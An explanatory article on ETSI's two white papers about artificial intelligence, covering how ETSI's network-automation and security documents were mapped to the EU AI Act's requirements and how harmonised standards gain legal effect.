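# ETSI's white papers on artificial intelligence and the EU AI Act

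## What ETSI is and how its documents relate to EU law

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a non-profit standards organisation in Sophia Antipolis, France. Its members write the technical documents that let phones, networks and other information systems from different makers work together. In June 2020 some of those members published a white paper on what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for ETSI's work. In December 2022 a partly different group published another on how ETSI's documents could support the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft.

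The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. EU law gives special legal effect to only some standards, so how much a document supporting the Act matters to a company depends on what kind of document it is and whether the European Commission asked for it.

### Who belongs to ETSI

ETSI reported more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries in its press release for the 2022 paper (ETSI, 2022). They include large and small companies, research institutes, universities, governments and public bodies, and each joins in its own name. An equipment maker such as Huawei or Nokia can send its engineers to the groups that draft documents.

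CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) work differently from ETSI. Their members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany, and a company that wants to influence a text usually goes through the organisation in its own country. A 2012 EU regulation recognises only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as European standards organisations. It also requires them to support the participation of four associations that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses.

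The difference in membership matters somewhat less for ETSI's most formal documents. According to ETSI's *The role we have in Europe*, national standards organisations run the public enquiry on each of ETSI's European Standards and cast their countries' votes on it. The approved text then becomes a national standard across the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Since 1990, an agreement has also let ETSI, CEN and CENELEC set up joint committees. JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the AI Act standards, belongs only to CEN and CENELEC.

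### What ETSI publishes

ETSI drafts its documents in technical committees and in industry specification groups, which members can set up fairly quickly around a single technology. Technical committees produce *technical reports*, which explain or survey a subject without setting requirements, and *technical specifications*, which contain requirements. The committee that drafts a technical specification also approves it, without a vote of the wider membership. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the technical specification as the choice when a text has to reach the market quickly.

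Industry specification groups publish their own two types of document, group reports and group specifications. A *group report* is purely informative. ETSI's *Understanding standards* says that a *group specification* "provides technical requirements or explanatory material or both". A group specification may therefore contain only explanatory material, and a reader has to open it to find out whether it sets any requirements. This matters for AI because much of ETSI's early work on it came from industry specification groups.

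The *European Standard*, whose number begins with EN, contains requirements and goes through the national enquiry and vote. (An "ETSI Standard" is a different document, approved by ETSI's whole membership.) Only a European Standard can become a harmonised standard, the kind with legal effect, and most never do. ETSI's EN 304 223, for example, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that it builds on British and American security guidance and on a British government code of practice. But following EN 304 223 gives a company no special standing under the AI Act, because the Commission did not request it for that purpose.

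Unlike these types of document, a white paper is an essay by named people about what ETSI is doing and what they think it should do next. It contains no requirements for products, and its recommendations don't bind anyone, including ETSI's own committees.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the method open. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number or a test. A harmonised standard supplies those details. The Commission outlined the procedure for these standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has now completed that procedure.

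1. The law creates a duty. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised bodies. For high-risk AI it did so in May 2023, addressing CEN and CENELEC and leaving ETSI out, with a deadline of April 2025.
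3. The body drafts the standard, and the national organisations comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and also a later one of August 2025. They announced the publication of EN 18286 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), at the end of July 2026.
4. The Commission assesses whether the text meets the request and covers the legal requirements.
5. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.
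6. From the day of citation, a provider that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity: authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Between late July and mid-October, EN 18286 was a finished European standard that any company could follow, but following it gave no presumption of conformity. That legal effect began with the Commission's decision, nearly three and a half years after its request, and required no change to the standard's wording.

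The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to work out how to show that its training data are good enough. An authority can also try to prove that a particular product breaks the law despite the presumption. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but not using them is expensive for some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside examiner, if it has applied harmonised standards. Where the product contains high-risk AI, the amended AI Act allows this only if harmonised standards also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. The only substitute for those standards is a set of "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt.

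None of the three bodies can start this process alone. A European Standard that ETSI writes without a request from the Commission remains an ordinary voluntary standard, even if it passes the national vote and companies adopt it worldwide. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but the code cannot give a presumption of conformity.

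More requests may follow, because an amendment of July 2026 requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. The amendment refers to the European standardisation organisations in general, so ETSI may or may not be given some of the work.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The relevant requirements of the Act apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An organisation that uses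 the system in its work is a deployer.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find, assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria, and check them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write, and keep current, documents that show how the system complies |
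| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give deployers instructions, and make the system clear enough for them to interpret its output |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it |
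| 17 | Quality management | Run a documented system of procedures that ensures compliance with the Act |

Articles 9 to 15 describe properties of the system and its paperwork, while Article 17 concerns how the provider's organisation works. A test laboratory can examine logging or accuracy but can do much less to check a company's internal procedures. This difference affects which articles a body of telecom engineers is well placed to help with.

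The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported a transition period of two or three years for the high-risk provisions, which meant August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for the products in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of those dates. It postponed the application of the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

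So at the end of 2026, no provider has a legal duty to meet the requirements in the table. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. The lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The Act could formally have applied without harmonised standards, but the EU decided that companies could not reasonably be expected to comply without them. This suggests that the Act depends heavily on the bodies asked to write them.

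The same amendment made only small changes to the requirements themselves. It extended some relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, including a simplified form for the technical documentation. It also linked Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its relevant conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A standard written for one law can therefore help a company comply with the other.

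### The two white papers and their authors

ETSI White Paper No. 34, *Artificial Intelligence and future directions for ETSI*, by Frost, Ben Meriem and colleagues (2020), has twelve authors. They came from four network operators (Orange, PT Portugal, Vodafone and Telecom Italia), the technology companies Huawei, Nokia, NEC and HPE, and two small organisations, Cadzow Consulting and eG4U. White Paper No. 52, *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence*, by Mueck, Forbes and colleagues (2022), appeared in December 2022. A second edition, Mueck, Forbes and colleagues (2023), followed in February 2023 with the same eleven authors, who worked for Intel, Huawei, NEC, Ericsson, the tractor maker John Deere, Cadzow Communications, eG4U, Usability Labs and Human Factors. Lindsay Frost, Raymond Forbes, Scott Cadzow and Suno Wood wrote for both papers. Neither list includes anyone from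 a regulator or a government, and the later one includes no network operators. Most of the employers make or run the kind of system that AI standards would cover. This is ordinary at ETSI, where members do the writing, but it means that both papers are insiders' accounts of how much ETSI has to offer.

Mueck and colleagues call the 2020 paper a "forefather" of theirs and trace both back to two earlier white papers on telecom networks. One, from October 2016, describes the Generic Autonomic Network Architecture (GANA), a reference design for networks that manage themselves. The other, from October 2017, prepared the way for Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI), an ETSI group that designs AI-assisted network management. ETSI thus first took up AI as a tool for running networks, some years before the EU proposed to regulate its use in hiring or medicine.

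## The 2020 paper: a survey of ETSI's AI work and seven recommendations

The 2020 paper began as a trial while ETSI was preparing its Technology Radar, a review of technical trends that might affect its work. ETSI wanted to study one trend in depth and test how it could respond. According to Toche, Boswarthick and colleagues (2021), in *ETSI Technology Radar*, the editors chose AI, which led to the white paper. Frost and colleagues wrote it to summarise how ETSI's technical bodies were using AI, look at what industry and other standards organisations were doing, and suggest directions for ETSI.

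The 2020 paper defines AI as "a means to derive insights automatically from data", based on statistical learning methods. A system extracts knowledge from training data and may continue learning while in use, or engineers may retrain it offline. The definition doesn't specify how the insights are used. The European Commission's overview of AI standardisation cites a 2019 OECD definition, under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A program that ranks job applicants fits both definitions, but only the OECD's covers the program's effect on the applicants.

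The narrower definition suits engineers who treat AI as a component. Frost and colleagues write that ETSI's members are strongly interested in AI as a "tool", for example in designing network architectures and operating processes. Most of the finished work the paper describes is about running networks.

### Running a network with AI

ETSI works on 5G mainly through 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile standards. In a 5G radio network, a trained model could choose the best beams and power levels for a cell at each transmission interval. In the core network, an analytics function gives other functions information about the network or particular customers' behaviour. 3GPP specifies what this function offers and how other functions get its results, but leaves the AI inside it to the manufacturer. This lets equipment from different makers work together while the makers compete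 on their models. It also means that buyers can learn little about the quality of a product's model from its compliance with the standard.

Several ETSI groups go further and design systems that manage whole networks. They include ENI, ZSM (which works on "zero-touch" management) and the committee behind GANA. All of them rely on the closed loop, a cycle in which software measures the network, changes it and measures the result. For example, the software might detect that a mobile cell beside a stadium slows down during every match, adjust the network and check whether the cell speeds up. ZSM's documents use a four-step model: observe, orient, decide and act. ETSI's *Network & Service Automation with AI* (2019) describes the same model as the basis of ENI's architecture.

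1. The system observes. It collects data from network equipment, cloud infrastructure, phones and management systems, and takes the match calendar from an external database.
2. It orients, which means interpreting the data. It converts them to a common format, compares them with past matches and predicts congestion within the hour.
3. It decides on a response that the operator's policies allow, such as more transmission power, a different antenna tilt or an additional virtual network element.
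4. It acts by sending the new configuration to the network. Then it measures the effect, and the cycle starts again.

Operators can choose how much of this to automate. Frost and colleagues describe systems that only summarise the state of the network for a human expert, systems that propose an action for a person to approve, and systems that carry out the action. An ENI report divides the range into six stages from "No AI" to "full AI", and Frost and colleagues add that no network was at either extreme. Mueck and Licciardi (2025), in *AI and Autonomous Networks*, describe operators as still trying to reach level 4 on a similar scale, where level 5 is the highest.

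Full automation removes the person who might have noticed a bad decision. Frost and colleagues list incorrect models, insufficient training data and faster inappropriate responses among the risks of AI. One change can also set off others. If the stadium cell raises its power, it may interfere with neighbouring cells, and their loops will react. ZSM was working on ways for loops to coordinate and to pass problems upwards, but had not finished them.

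### Connected devices, health and emergencies

Outside network management, much of the work the paper lists as AI was preparatory. ETSI's group on connected devices (SmartM2M) was drafting two reports on combining AI with oneM2M, a shared platform standard for the Internet of Things. One covered the architecture. For the other, the group would test, among other things, whether the platform itself could offer AI functions, such as a classification algorithm that several applications could call.

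The group on Context Information Management (CIM) had specified a way to exchange data together with their origin, licence and quality. This could help a developer decide whether to trust a dataset, though CIM had not defined any connection points for AI platforms. A committee on body-worn sensors had an architecture that AI systems might use, but had not documented any use cases for them. The augmented reality group was in a similar position, with a framework that could display an AI system's output. Frost and colleagues seem to include such work because AI could use it, a broad criterion that almost any data standard would meet.

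The 2020 paper has a section on health, with examples such as pattern recognition in mammograms, but it cites no document from ETSI's eHealth group and reports only that the group was "actively discussing" AI. Nearly five years later, Mueck and Licciardi describe the group as still developing a guide to the role of AI in health. In 2020, the emergency communications committee was updating two specifications to account for connected devices and AI, and planned to investigate the use of AI in emergency response.

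### Security and the origin of SAI

Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) was the only group in the survey that ETSI had created to address problems with AI itself. ETSI (2019) announced it on 1 October 2019, with BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei, Telefónica and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, as founding members. A few months later the group chose a chair from BT and vice chairs from the NCSC and Huawei, as ETSI (2020) reported.

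SAI had three aims: to protect AI systems from attack, to defend against attacks that use AI, and to use AI to improve security. These aims depend on one another. For instance, a company might install an AI tool to detect intrusions, and an attacker might then corrupt the data the tool learns from.

The announcement listed three initial documents, and by June 2020 the plan had grown to five. The European Commission gives the publication dates of the earliest three. The later versions appear in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), and in a list of publications by Cadzow (2025).

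| Planned document | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Which threats to AI matter most, and what SAI should work on | Published December 2020; new version, as a technical report, January 2025 |
| Threat ontology | A common vocabulary for AI threats, and how they differ from threats to older systems | New version, as a technical specification, March 2025 |
| Data supply chain | Where developers get training data, and how to protect the data from tampering | Published August 2021 |
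| Mitigation strategy | Existing and possible defences | Published March 2021 |
| Security testing | Methods for testing AI components, and the limits of those methods | Technical report, July 2024 |

SAI planned the security testing document as a specification but published it four years later as a report. The threat ontology changed from a report to a specification. Because the early documents were reports, they were mostly useful for understanding the problem, and a company could not yet have certified a product against them.

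SAI was an industry specification group, and ETSI's rules do not let such groups do work covered by a standardisation request. This became a disadvantage once the AI Act was coming. In October 2023, ETSI announced that SAI would become a technical committee so that it could contribute to requests under the AI Act and other laws (ETSI, 2023). But the Commission had sent the AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC five months earlier, so the change made SAI eligible for this kind of work but did not give it any under the Act.

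The new committee first met on 4 December 2023. It adopted 11 work items and elected Scott Cadzow, an author of both white papers, as chair (ETSI, 2023). Its remit had widened to include a fourth aim, covering the effects of AI on the security and safety of society (Mueck, 2024, *Cooperation between ETSI and JTC21*). Cadzow counted 16 publications in the committee's first 18 months.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

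The 2020 paper comes closest to the later concerns of the AI Act in its discussion of testing. Frost and colleagues distinguish between offline and online models. An operator trains an *offline* model in a separate environment and can test it there before exposing it to real data. The model that passes the test is the one that runs in the network, at least until the next retraining. An *online* model keeps learning from live data after deployment, so its behaviour can move away from what the tester saw, and a certificate issued for it may be out of date within months.

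Two ETSI committees, one for network interoperability testing (INT) and one for testing methods (MTS), planned a general test framework for both cases. It would cover every stage from design to the testing of a complete network of certified models. INT had also proposed a life cycle that ran from development through training, testing and certification to deployment, with separate roles for a regulator or auditor, an independent tester and a certifier. The 2020 paper described this work as a good match with the Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020, which had called for testing and certification centres.

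The 2020 paper doesn't explain how certification would work for an online model. Its list of test types includes self-testing, which might keep up with a changing model, but it leaves the details to other documents. Self-testing would also need some outside check, because a model that has learned something wrong may fail to detect its own errors.

### The table and the gap on ethics

A table near the middle of the paper maps 15 ETSI groups to 12 topics. The topics are terminology, use cases, the EU's ethics guidelines, explainability, security, architecture, the management of AI components, dataset quality, interoperability, test methods, performance indicators and the maturity of AI systems. A mark shows whether a group is "considering" a topic, has "started" on it or is "strong" in it.

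The paper calls this mapping preliminary. It defines the topics but not the three levels, so a reader can't tell how much work makes a group "strong". A mark doesn't mean that a finished document exists, since the paper lists 13 documents as still in progress, including all five of SAI's. The mapping also has no column for ETSI's Human Factors committee, and the survey never describes that committee's work, although the paper's summary says it was considering AI's impact on people. The European Commission later reported that the committee was organising work on human oversight and on explanations that people with different abilities can understand.

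Ethics seems to have received the least work of any topic. Toche and colleagues, who reprinted the table in 2021, report that this work was mainly in eHealth and SAI, two of the 15 groups. Work on dataset quality was not much further along. SAI had begun its report on data supply, and CIM could label data with quality information, but the 2020 paper still called on ETSI's technical bodies to investigate how to assess a dataset.

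In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven requirements that included accountability, transparency, non-discrimination and societal well-being. Frost and colleagues write that such guidelines are by nature hard to encode in specifications, implement in products or verify in practice, which was part of the difficulty with ethics. Engineers have no test for societal well-being comparable to checking whether a device sends a message in the right format.

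The 2020 paper also raises a concern about cost. If public or private buyers made compliance a condition of purchase, the burden could fall especially on small firms, which would have to prove that they met requirements nobody knew how to test. This reasonable concern supports the case for standards, because a small firm gains more than a large one from a clear test that someone else has written.

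### The seven recommendations

The first recommendation was a coordinated approach to AI across ETSI. ETSI followed up by launching OCG AI, its coordination group for AI. On the group's page, ETSI dates the launch to June 2020, the month the paper appeared. Lindsay Frost, the paper's editor, chaired the group until late 2022, when Markus Mueck, lead author of the next white paper, took over.

ETSI's *Terms of Reference for OCG sub-group on Artificial Intelligence (OCG AI)* (2021) open the group to all ETSI members and invite the Commission to take part. The group exchanges information between technical bodies, looks for gaps and answers the Commission's questions about AI standards. It may not write standards itself, so when it finds a topic nobody is working on, it needs members to volunteer. Toche and colleagues described the group in 2021 as a trial, but ETSI still listed a chair and two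 vice chairs for it in its 2026 conference programme.

Frost and colleagues also wanted a complete and regularly updated map of "AI as a tool" in ETSI. OCG AI's terms of reference require it to keep such an overview and make it public. *Overview of AI Activities in ETSI* (Frost, 2022) reports that by October 2022 the group had sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all technical bodies. By then the purpose had changed, and the answers listed ETSI's documents under the subjects of the Commission's draft standardisation request. Mueck and colleagues took up the same task in their white paper, and a later ETSI report goes through the AI Act article by article.

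The third recommendation was to evaluate the technical impact of the ethics guidelines. Technical bodies would share their analysis, so that each did not have to learn the subject alone. The paper also said that ETSI and its members "should consider committing" to an ethical mission statement, a promise to develop standards that comply with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU guidelines. OCG AI's terms of reference include the evaluation but not the mission statement, as does the chapter on AI by Toche and colleagues. The statement might have had little effect anyway, because it would not have explained how an engineer should check that a specification complies with a declaration of rights.

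The 2020 paper recommended that ETSI support interoperability and interchangeability by identifying the points at which AI components connect, so that one could replace another. It presented this as a pragmatic way to manage part of the risk of bias, because an operator could swap out a biased model. That helps only if someone detects the bias and the replacement doesn't share it, and models that learned from similar data may well share the same bias. ETSI's later work was mostly on exchanging data. CIM, for example, published specifications that can be used to send information to or about AI systems and to store their past results for human review. These specifications make data portable between systems but do not make the models interchangeable.

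The recommendation on testing and validation led to more documents. The 2020 paper called for specifications that are "testable" by design, and expressed the hope that INT's project on testing AI models would become a strong international reference. Frost's 2022 slides list two technical reports from INT, TR 103 748 and TR 103 749, as relevant to assessing whether AI systems conform to the draft Act. A further report, TR 103 910, describes how to test machine-learning systems and gives metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. All three are reports, and none sets a pass mark. The testing methods committee now has its own AI working group, responsible for methods of testing, documenting and certifying trustworthy AI.

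The paper's sixth subject was datasets, and it proposed that technical bodies find ways to assess the quality of the data used to train and test AI. SAI's report on data supply, published the following year, dealt more with the origin and integrity of data than with their quality. In 2022 Frost gave his personal opinion that ETSI needed a new committee for data and AI. ETSI planned the first meeting of a data committee for April 2025. Mueck (2026), in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, describes the committee's main current task as supporting the EU's Data Act, a separate law from the AI Act, so the committee may still be giving little attention to the quality of training data.

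The last recommendation was to use ETSI's partnerships with other organisations, through joint technical work, shared events and open-source projects. Frost started on this within months. *Landscaping AI Standards* (Frost, 2020) presented a catalogue, compiled with the StandICT project, that already covered AI documents from 160 other organisations.

The 2020 paper also surveyed such bodies, but much more briefly. Its only entry for CEN and CENELEC, under national and regional organisations, was for a focus group that was drawing up a roadmap for AI standards. JTC 21 took over from that focus group in June 2021, and the Commission notes that ETSI proposed a formal collaboration with JTC 21 from the beginning.

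## The 2022–2023 paper: matching ETSI documents to the draft AI Act

The 2020 paper surveyed how ETSI's engineers were using AI. The next white paper was based on the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. Mueck and colleagues listed the ETSI documents that might help companies meet the draft's requirements. They worked from the Commission's original text, although they knew of a November 2022 compromise version and expected some of its changes to pass. One change would add critical digital infrastructure to the high-risk uses. An AI system that runs a telecom network might then itself have to comply with the Act, which would make ETSI's many documents on such systems more relevant.

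### How the authors made the match

ETSI deals with AI through specialised groups, each in its own field, rather than through a single committee. It counted thirteen such groups when it announced the paper. ETSI held a dialogue with them to find out what documents they had produced. The paper lists these documents under Articles 9 to 15 and 17, describes them as "of direct relevance" to the Act and recommends using them to implement it.

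Most entries give only a document's number and title. The paper's summary describes a match with "specific (sub-)Articles", but the lists match documents only to whole articles and give no reasons. A reader who wants to know why a network architecture is listed under record-keeping has to open the document and look for the connection. The paper also doesn't explain how the groups chose their documents or whether anyone checked the choices against the legal text.

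The second edition, two months later, changed only the matches for Article 10, adding four documents about SAREF, a shared vocabulary for data from connected devices. SAREF has extensions for eleven fields, from energy to lifts. If heating systems from two makers use the same term for room temperature, a developer can combine their data more easily. Shared terms help with labelling, but a consistently labelled dataset can still leave out whole groups of people. The other changes to the paper were small. For example, Mueck and colleagues corrected a citation that had given an ETSI report on broadband networks as the source of the Act's definition of AI.

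### What the lists contain

The table summarises the lists in the second edition, including each document's status as stated in the paper. The purposes in the last column are based on the documents' titles and the paper's descriptions.

| Article | Main documents listed | Status | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | GANA specification; a method for analysing threats and risks; four SAI reports; two reports on AI and testing | 2 specifications, 4 reports, 2 drafts | Self-managing networks; security analysis; threats to AI; testing |
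| 10 Data | GANA specification and five related reports; ENI architecture; CIM's data exchange; SAREF; a guide to AI in health | 6 specifications, 7 reports, 1 draft | Self-managing networks; exchanging and labelling data |
| 11 Technical documentation | None, only a note that work exists in the interoperability testing committee (INT) | – | – |
| 12 Record-keeping | GANA specification and four related reports; ENI architecture; two documents on distributed ledgers | 3 specifications, 5 reports | Self-managing networks; shared records that participants cannot later disown |
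| 13 Transparency | ENI architecture; SAI reports on explaining AI and tracing models | 1 specification, 2 reports | AI-assisted network management; understanding AI models |
| 14 Human oversight | ENI architecture; a report on confidence in autonomic functions | 1 specification, 1 draft | AI-assisted network management; testing self-managing functions |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reports on distributed ledgers, GANA-based security and AI computing platforms | 1 report, 2 drafts | Shared records; security of 5G networks; security of the hardware and software under an AI system |
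| 17 Quality management | Two reports on AI and testing | 1 report, 1 draft | Testing |

The lists have 40 entries but cover only 27 documents: eight specifications, 18 reports and one guide. None is a European Standard, so none could become a harmonised standard. The paper marks five of the 27 as drafts, and at least two more were unfinished. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists SAI's report on explaining AI as awaiting publication and its report on tracing models as an early draft. So only one of the three documents under Article 13, the ENI architecture, was available in early 2023.

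Many of the repeated entries are documents about running networks. The GANA specification appears under Articles 9, 10 and 12, and the ENI architecture under Articles 10, 12, 13 and 14. ETSI (2018) published the GANA specification almost three years before the Commission proposed the Act. The specification includes ways for self-managing networks to work alongside older management systems. *TR 103 627* (2022), also listed under Articles 10 (data) and 12 (record-keeping), gives recommendations for building self-management into IMS, the part of a network that handles calls over internet protocols. A self-managing network does collect data and may keep records of its actions, so these documents have some connection to both articles. But Article 10 is about the quality of the data that developers use to train and test a model, and a design for moving data around a network may do little to ensure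 that.

Some lists omit documents that a reader would expect to find there. The list for Article 10 leaves out SAI's 2021 report on the supply of training data, although the paper describes that report in a later chapter. SAI's report on defences against attacks on AI appears under risk management and not under Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. The lists may simply repeat what each group sent in.

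### Human oversight: relevant but not enough

Article 14 is a convenient test because it has one of the shortest lists. The draft required providers to design a high-risk system, including its human-machine interface, so that it could be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use.

An ENI system is a separate AI system that runs alongside an existing network and helps manage it. ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); System Architecture* (2021), the version on the list, defines two main modes. In recommendation mode, which every ENI system must support, ENI proposes changes that the network's own management can ignore. In the optional management mode, it sends commands. An operator can combine the two, for example by accepting commands for routine traffic while ENI only makes recommendations for everything else. ENI starts in recommendation mode by default and must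 request permission to change modes.

These rules give the network's side some control. Commands in management mode need its approval, and it can reject them. It can also approve all commands in advance and withdraw that approval at any time, but the withdrawal takes effect only once ENI has acknowledged it.

However, software can give the approval instead of a person. The approval comes from the "Assisted System", meaning the network that ENI helps, or from its "Designated Entity", which ETSI defines as a network management system, a controller or similar software. If ENI orders more transmission power for the mobile cell beside the stadium, a management program can approve the order without any engineer seeing it. An operator could choose to have an engineer approve such orders, but none of the 17 main requirements on modes of operation makes this compulsory or sets out what an engineer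 would need to see to judge a command.

ETSI also expected ENI to move "from proposing to implementing decisions" as it learned, and to become more autonomous as operators gained confidence in it. Where a network already has AI in its control loop, ENI may take part in real-time decisions, which a person would probably not have time to approve individually.

The other document under Article 14 is a draft report with guidelines for designing and testing autonomic functions, the parts of a network that manage themselves. It was still at an early stage in March 2023, according to Bezombes and colleagues. Because it is a technical report, it would contain no requirements even when finished.

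So the ENI architecture matches Article 14 only in the sense that it deals with some of the same subject, because it regulates when an AI system may act and when it may only advise. To be enough to show compliance, a document would have to cover everything the article requires, apply to the system in question and state its requirements so that an assessor could check them. The architecture's rules are about commands sent to a telecom network, so the maker of a recruitment program can't apply them. A network operator could, but would have to add the part about human oversight. In the specification's notice, ETSI also gives no warranty that the document "conforms to any law".

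Mueck and colleagues mostly claim only that the documents are relevant. They call them "potentially suitable" and write that some "may be used as a basis" for further work. But readers can easily mistake a list of numbered documents under each article of a law for a list of ways to comply with it.

### Security and ENISA's assessment

According to the paper, existing standards help much more with some requirements than with others. For documentation and quality management, "a lot of things can probably be reused", but there are "no silver bullets yet" for robustness and cybersecurity because researchers are still working on the problems.

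This admission is somewhat awkward for ETSI, which lists few documents for the requirements that could reuse existing standards. It lists none for Article 11 and two reports on testing for Article 17, one of which, judging by its title, is about using AI as a tool for testers. For quality management, Bezombes and colleagues point to ISO 9001, a general international standard that ETSI did not write. Much of the reusable material therefore belonged to other organisations, and ETSI's expertise was more useful for the technical requirements, where standards were harder to write.

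The ENISA study is a useful but not fully independent check on the security documents, because Scott Cadzow co-wrote both the study and the white paper. The study describes SAI as a "pre-standardisation group" whose reports explain threats and could lead to standards later. The white paper makes the bigger claim that SAI had "taken a global lead" in considering the security implications of AI. Both descriptions could be true, because a group can lead in studying a problem before anyone is ready to set requirements.

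ETSI's method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks, listed under Article 9, applies to a particular system, whereas compliance with ISO 9001 or with ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, applies to a whole organisation. Because the attacks that matter depend on what a system does and where it runs, Bezombes and colleagues recommend a system-specific analysis as well and name the ETSI method as one way to do it. ETSI was revising the method to take account of AI.

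They also found gaps that neither ETSI nor anyone else had filled:

- Article 15 of the draft named data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Defences against both were still a subject of research, and results from different studies were often not comparable.
- Existing standards did not fully reflect the special features of machine learning, especially in metrics and test procedures. A model will sometimes be wrong even without an attack, and testers cannot try every possible input.
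- Developers had no adequate way in practice to trace data and model components through their whole life, although several standards and drafts dealt with the subject.
- No standard adequately described the skills that auditors and testers of AI systems need, including in cybersecurity.

The first two gaps support the white paper's admission. A standard can require a provider to defend against adversarial examples, but it can hardly set a pass mark until researchers agree on how to measure such defences.

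The ENISA study also has a table matching ETSI documents to requirements of the draft Act. Only 11 of its 21 entries are among the white paper's 27 documents. The table includes ETSI's security standard for consumer devices and several documents on privacy, but nothing from ENI or SAI, although the study's main text discusses SAI's reports. For human oversight, the study refers to ISO/IEC 27001 and ETSI's general security controls. The study's narrower subject explains part of the difference. Even so, the small overlap between two lists that appeared a month apart and shared an author suggests that relevance depended heavily on who was judging it.

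### Five planned activities

ETSI's groups were also planning new work, some of it to fill gaps in the lists. The plan for human factors, which is longer than the other four combined, focuses first on the people who use AI systems, including people with disabilities. Under this plan, users should know, for example, if an insurer's system changes their premium based on their behaviour. They should also understand what a system cannot do, unlike the drivers who slept in cars that were only partly automated.

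On oversight, the plan covers a system's whole life, from the information a buyer gets to safe decommissioning, and includes ways to abort a command that the system has misunderstood. Another aim is for people and AI systems that work together to be able to predict and redirect each other's actions. The group was to produce requirements, with test procedures that manufacturers could use to document compliance. The plan is much closer to Article 14 than the ENI architecture is. ETSI's announcement of the paper also presented the human factors experts as its source of solutions for human oversight, but they had no finished document for the list. Some aims would be hard to test, such as ensuring that a person and a machine share beliefs about the state of the world.

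The second activity was a **glossary and standards landscape**. ETSI would agree on terms and look for existing software standards that could apply to AI, unchanged or with revisions, to avoid repeating old work. Bezombes and colleagues also made common terms their first recommendation, but they reported that JTC 21 would base all its work on the terminology of the international bodies ISO and IEC. A separate ETSI glossary could have made terminology less consistent unless it used the same terms.

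Work on **robustness and certification** would produce test methods, quality metrics and basic security requirements for the computing platforms that AI runs on. It would also produce an industry guide with ideas for a network of laboratories to certify AI models. The plan covered only selected classes of system, and its only example was self-managing networks, so ETSI was starting with the systems it knew best. The methods might carry over to medical or recruitment systems, but the paper doesn't show how.

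The plan for **testing-based conformity assessment** had a wider scope. Under the draft Act, an assessor would mainly examine a provider's technical documentation, so the plan proposed a consistent way to record quality and test results. It also proposed separating failures by cause. For example, a recruitment program might reject good applicants because of a programming mistake, which the provider can fix in the code, or because of unrepresentative training data, which requires better data and a retrained model. The first step was only a catalogue of guidelines and procedures in preparation for standards.

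TR 103 910, ETSI's later report on testing machine-learning systems, covers some of these topics, although the white paper doesn't mention it by number. The report also fits the test methods into the life cycle of a typical application, according to the Software Engineering For Distributed Systems Group's *ETSI TR 103 910 Published*. An early draft already existed in March 2023, so the report may well have come from this plan.

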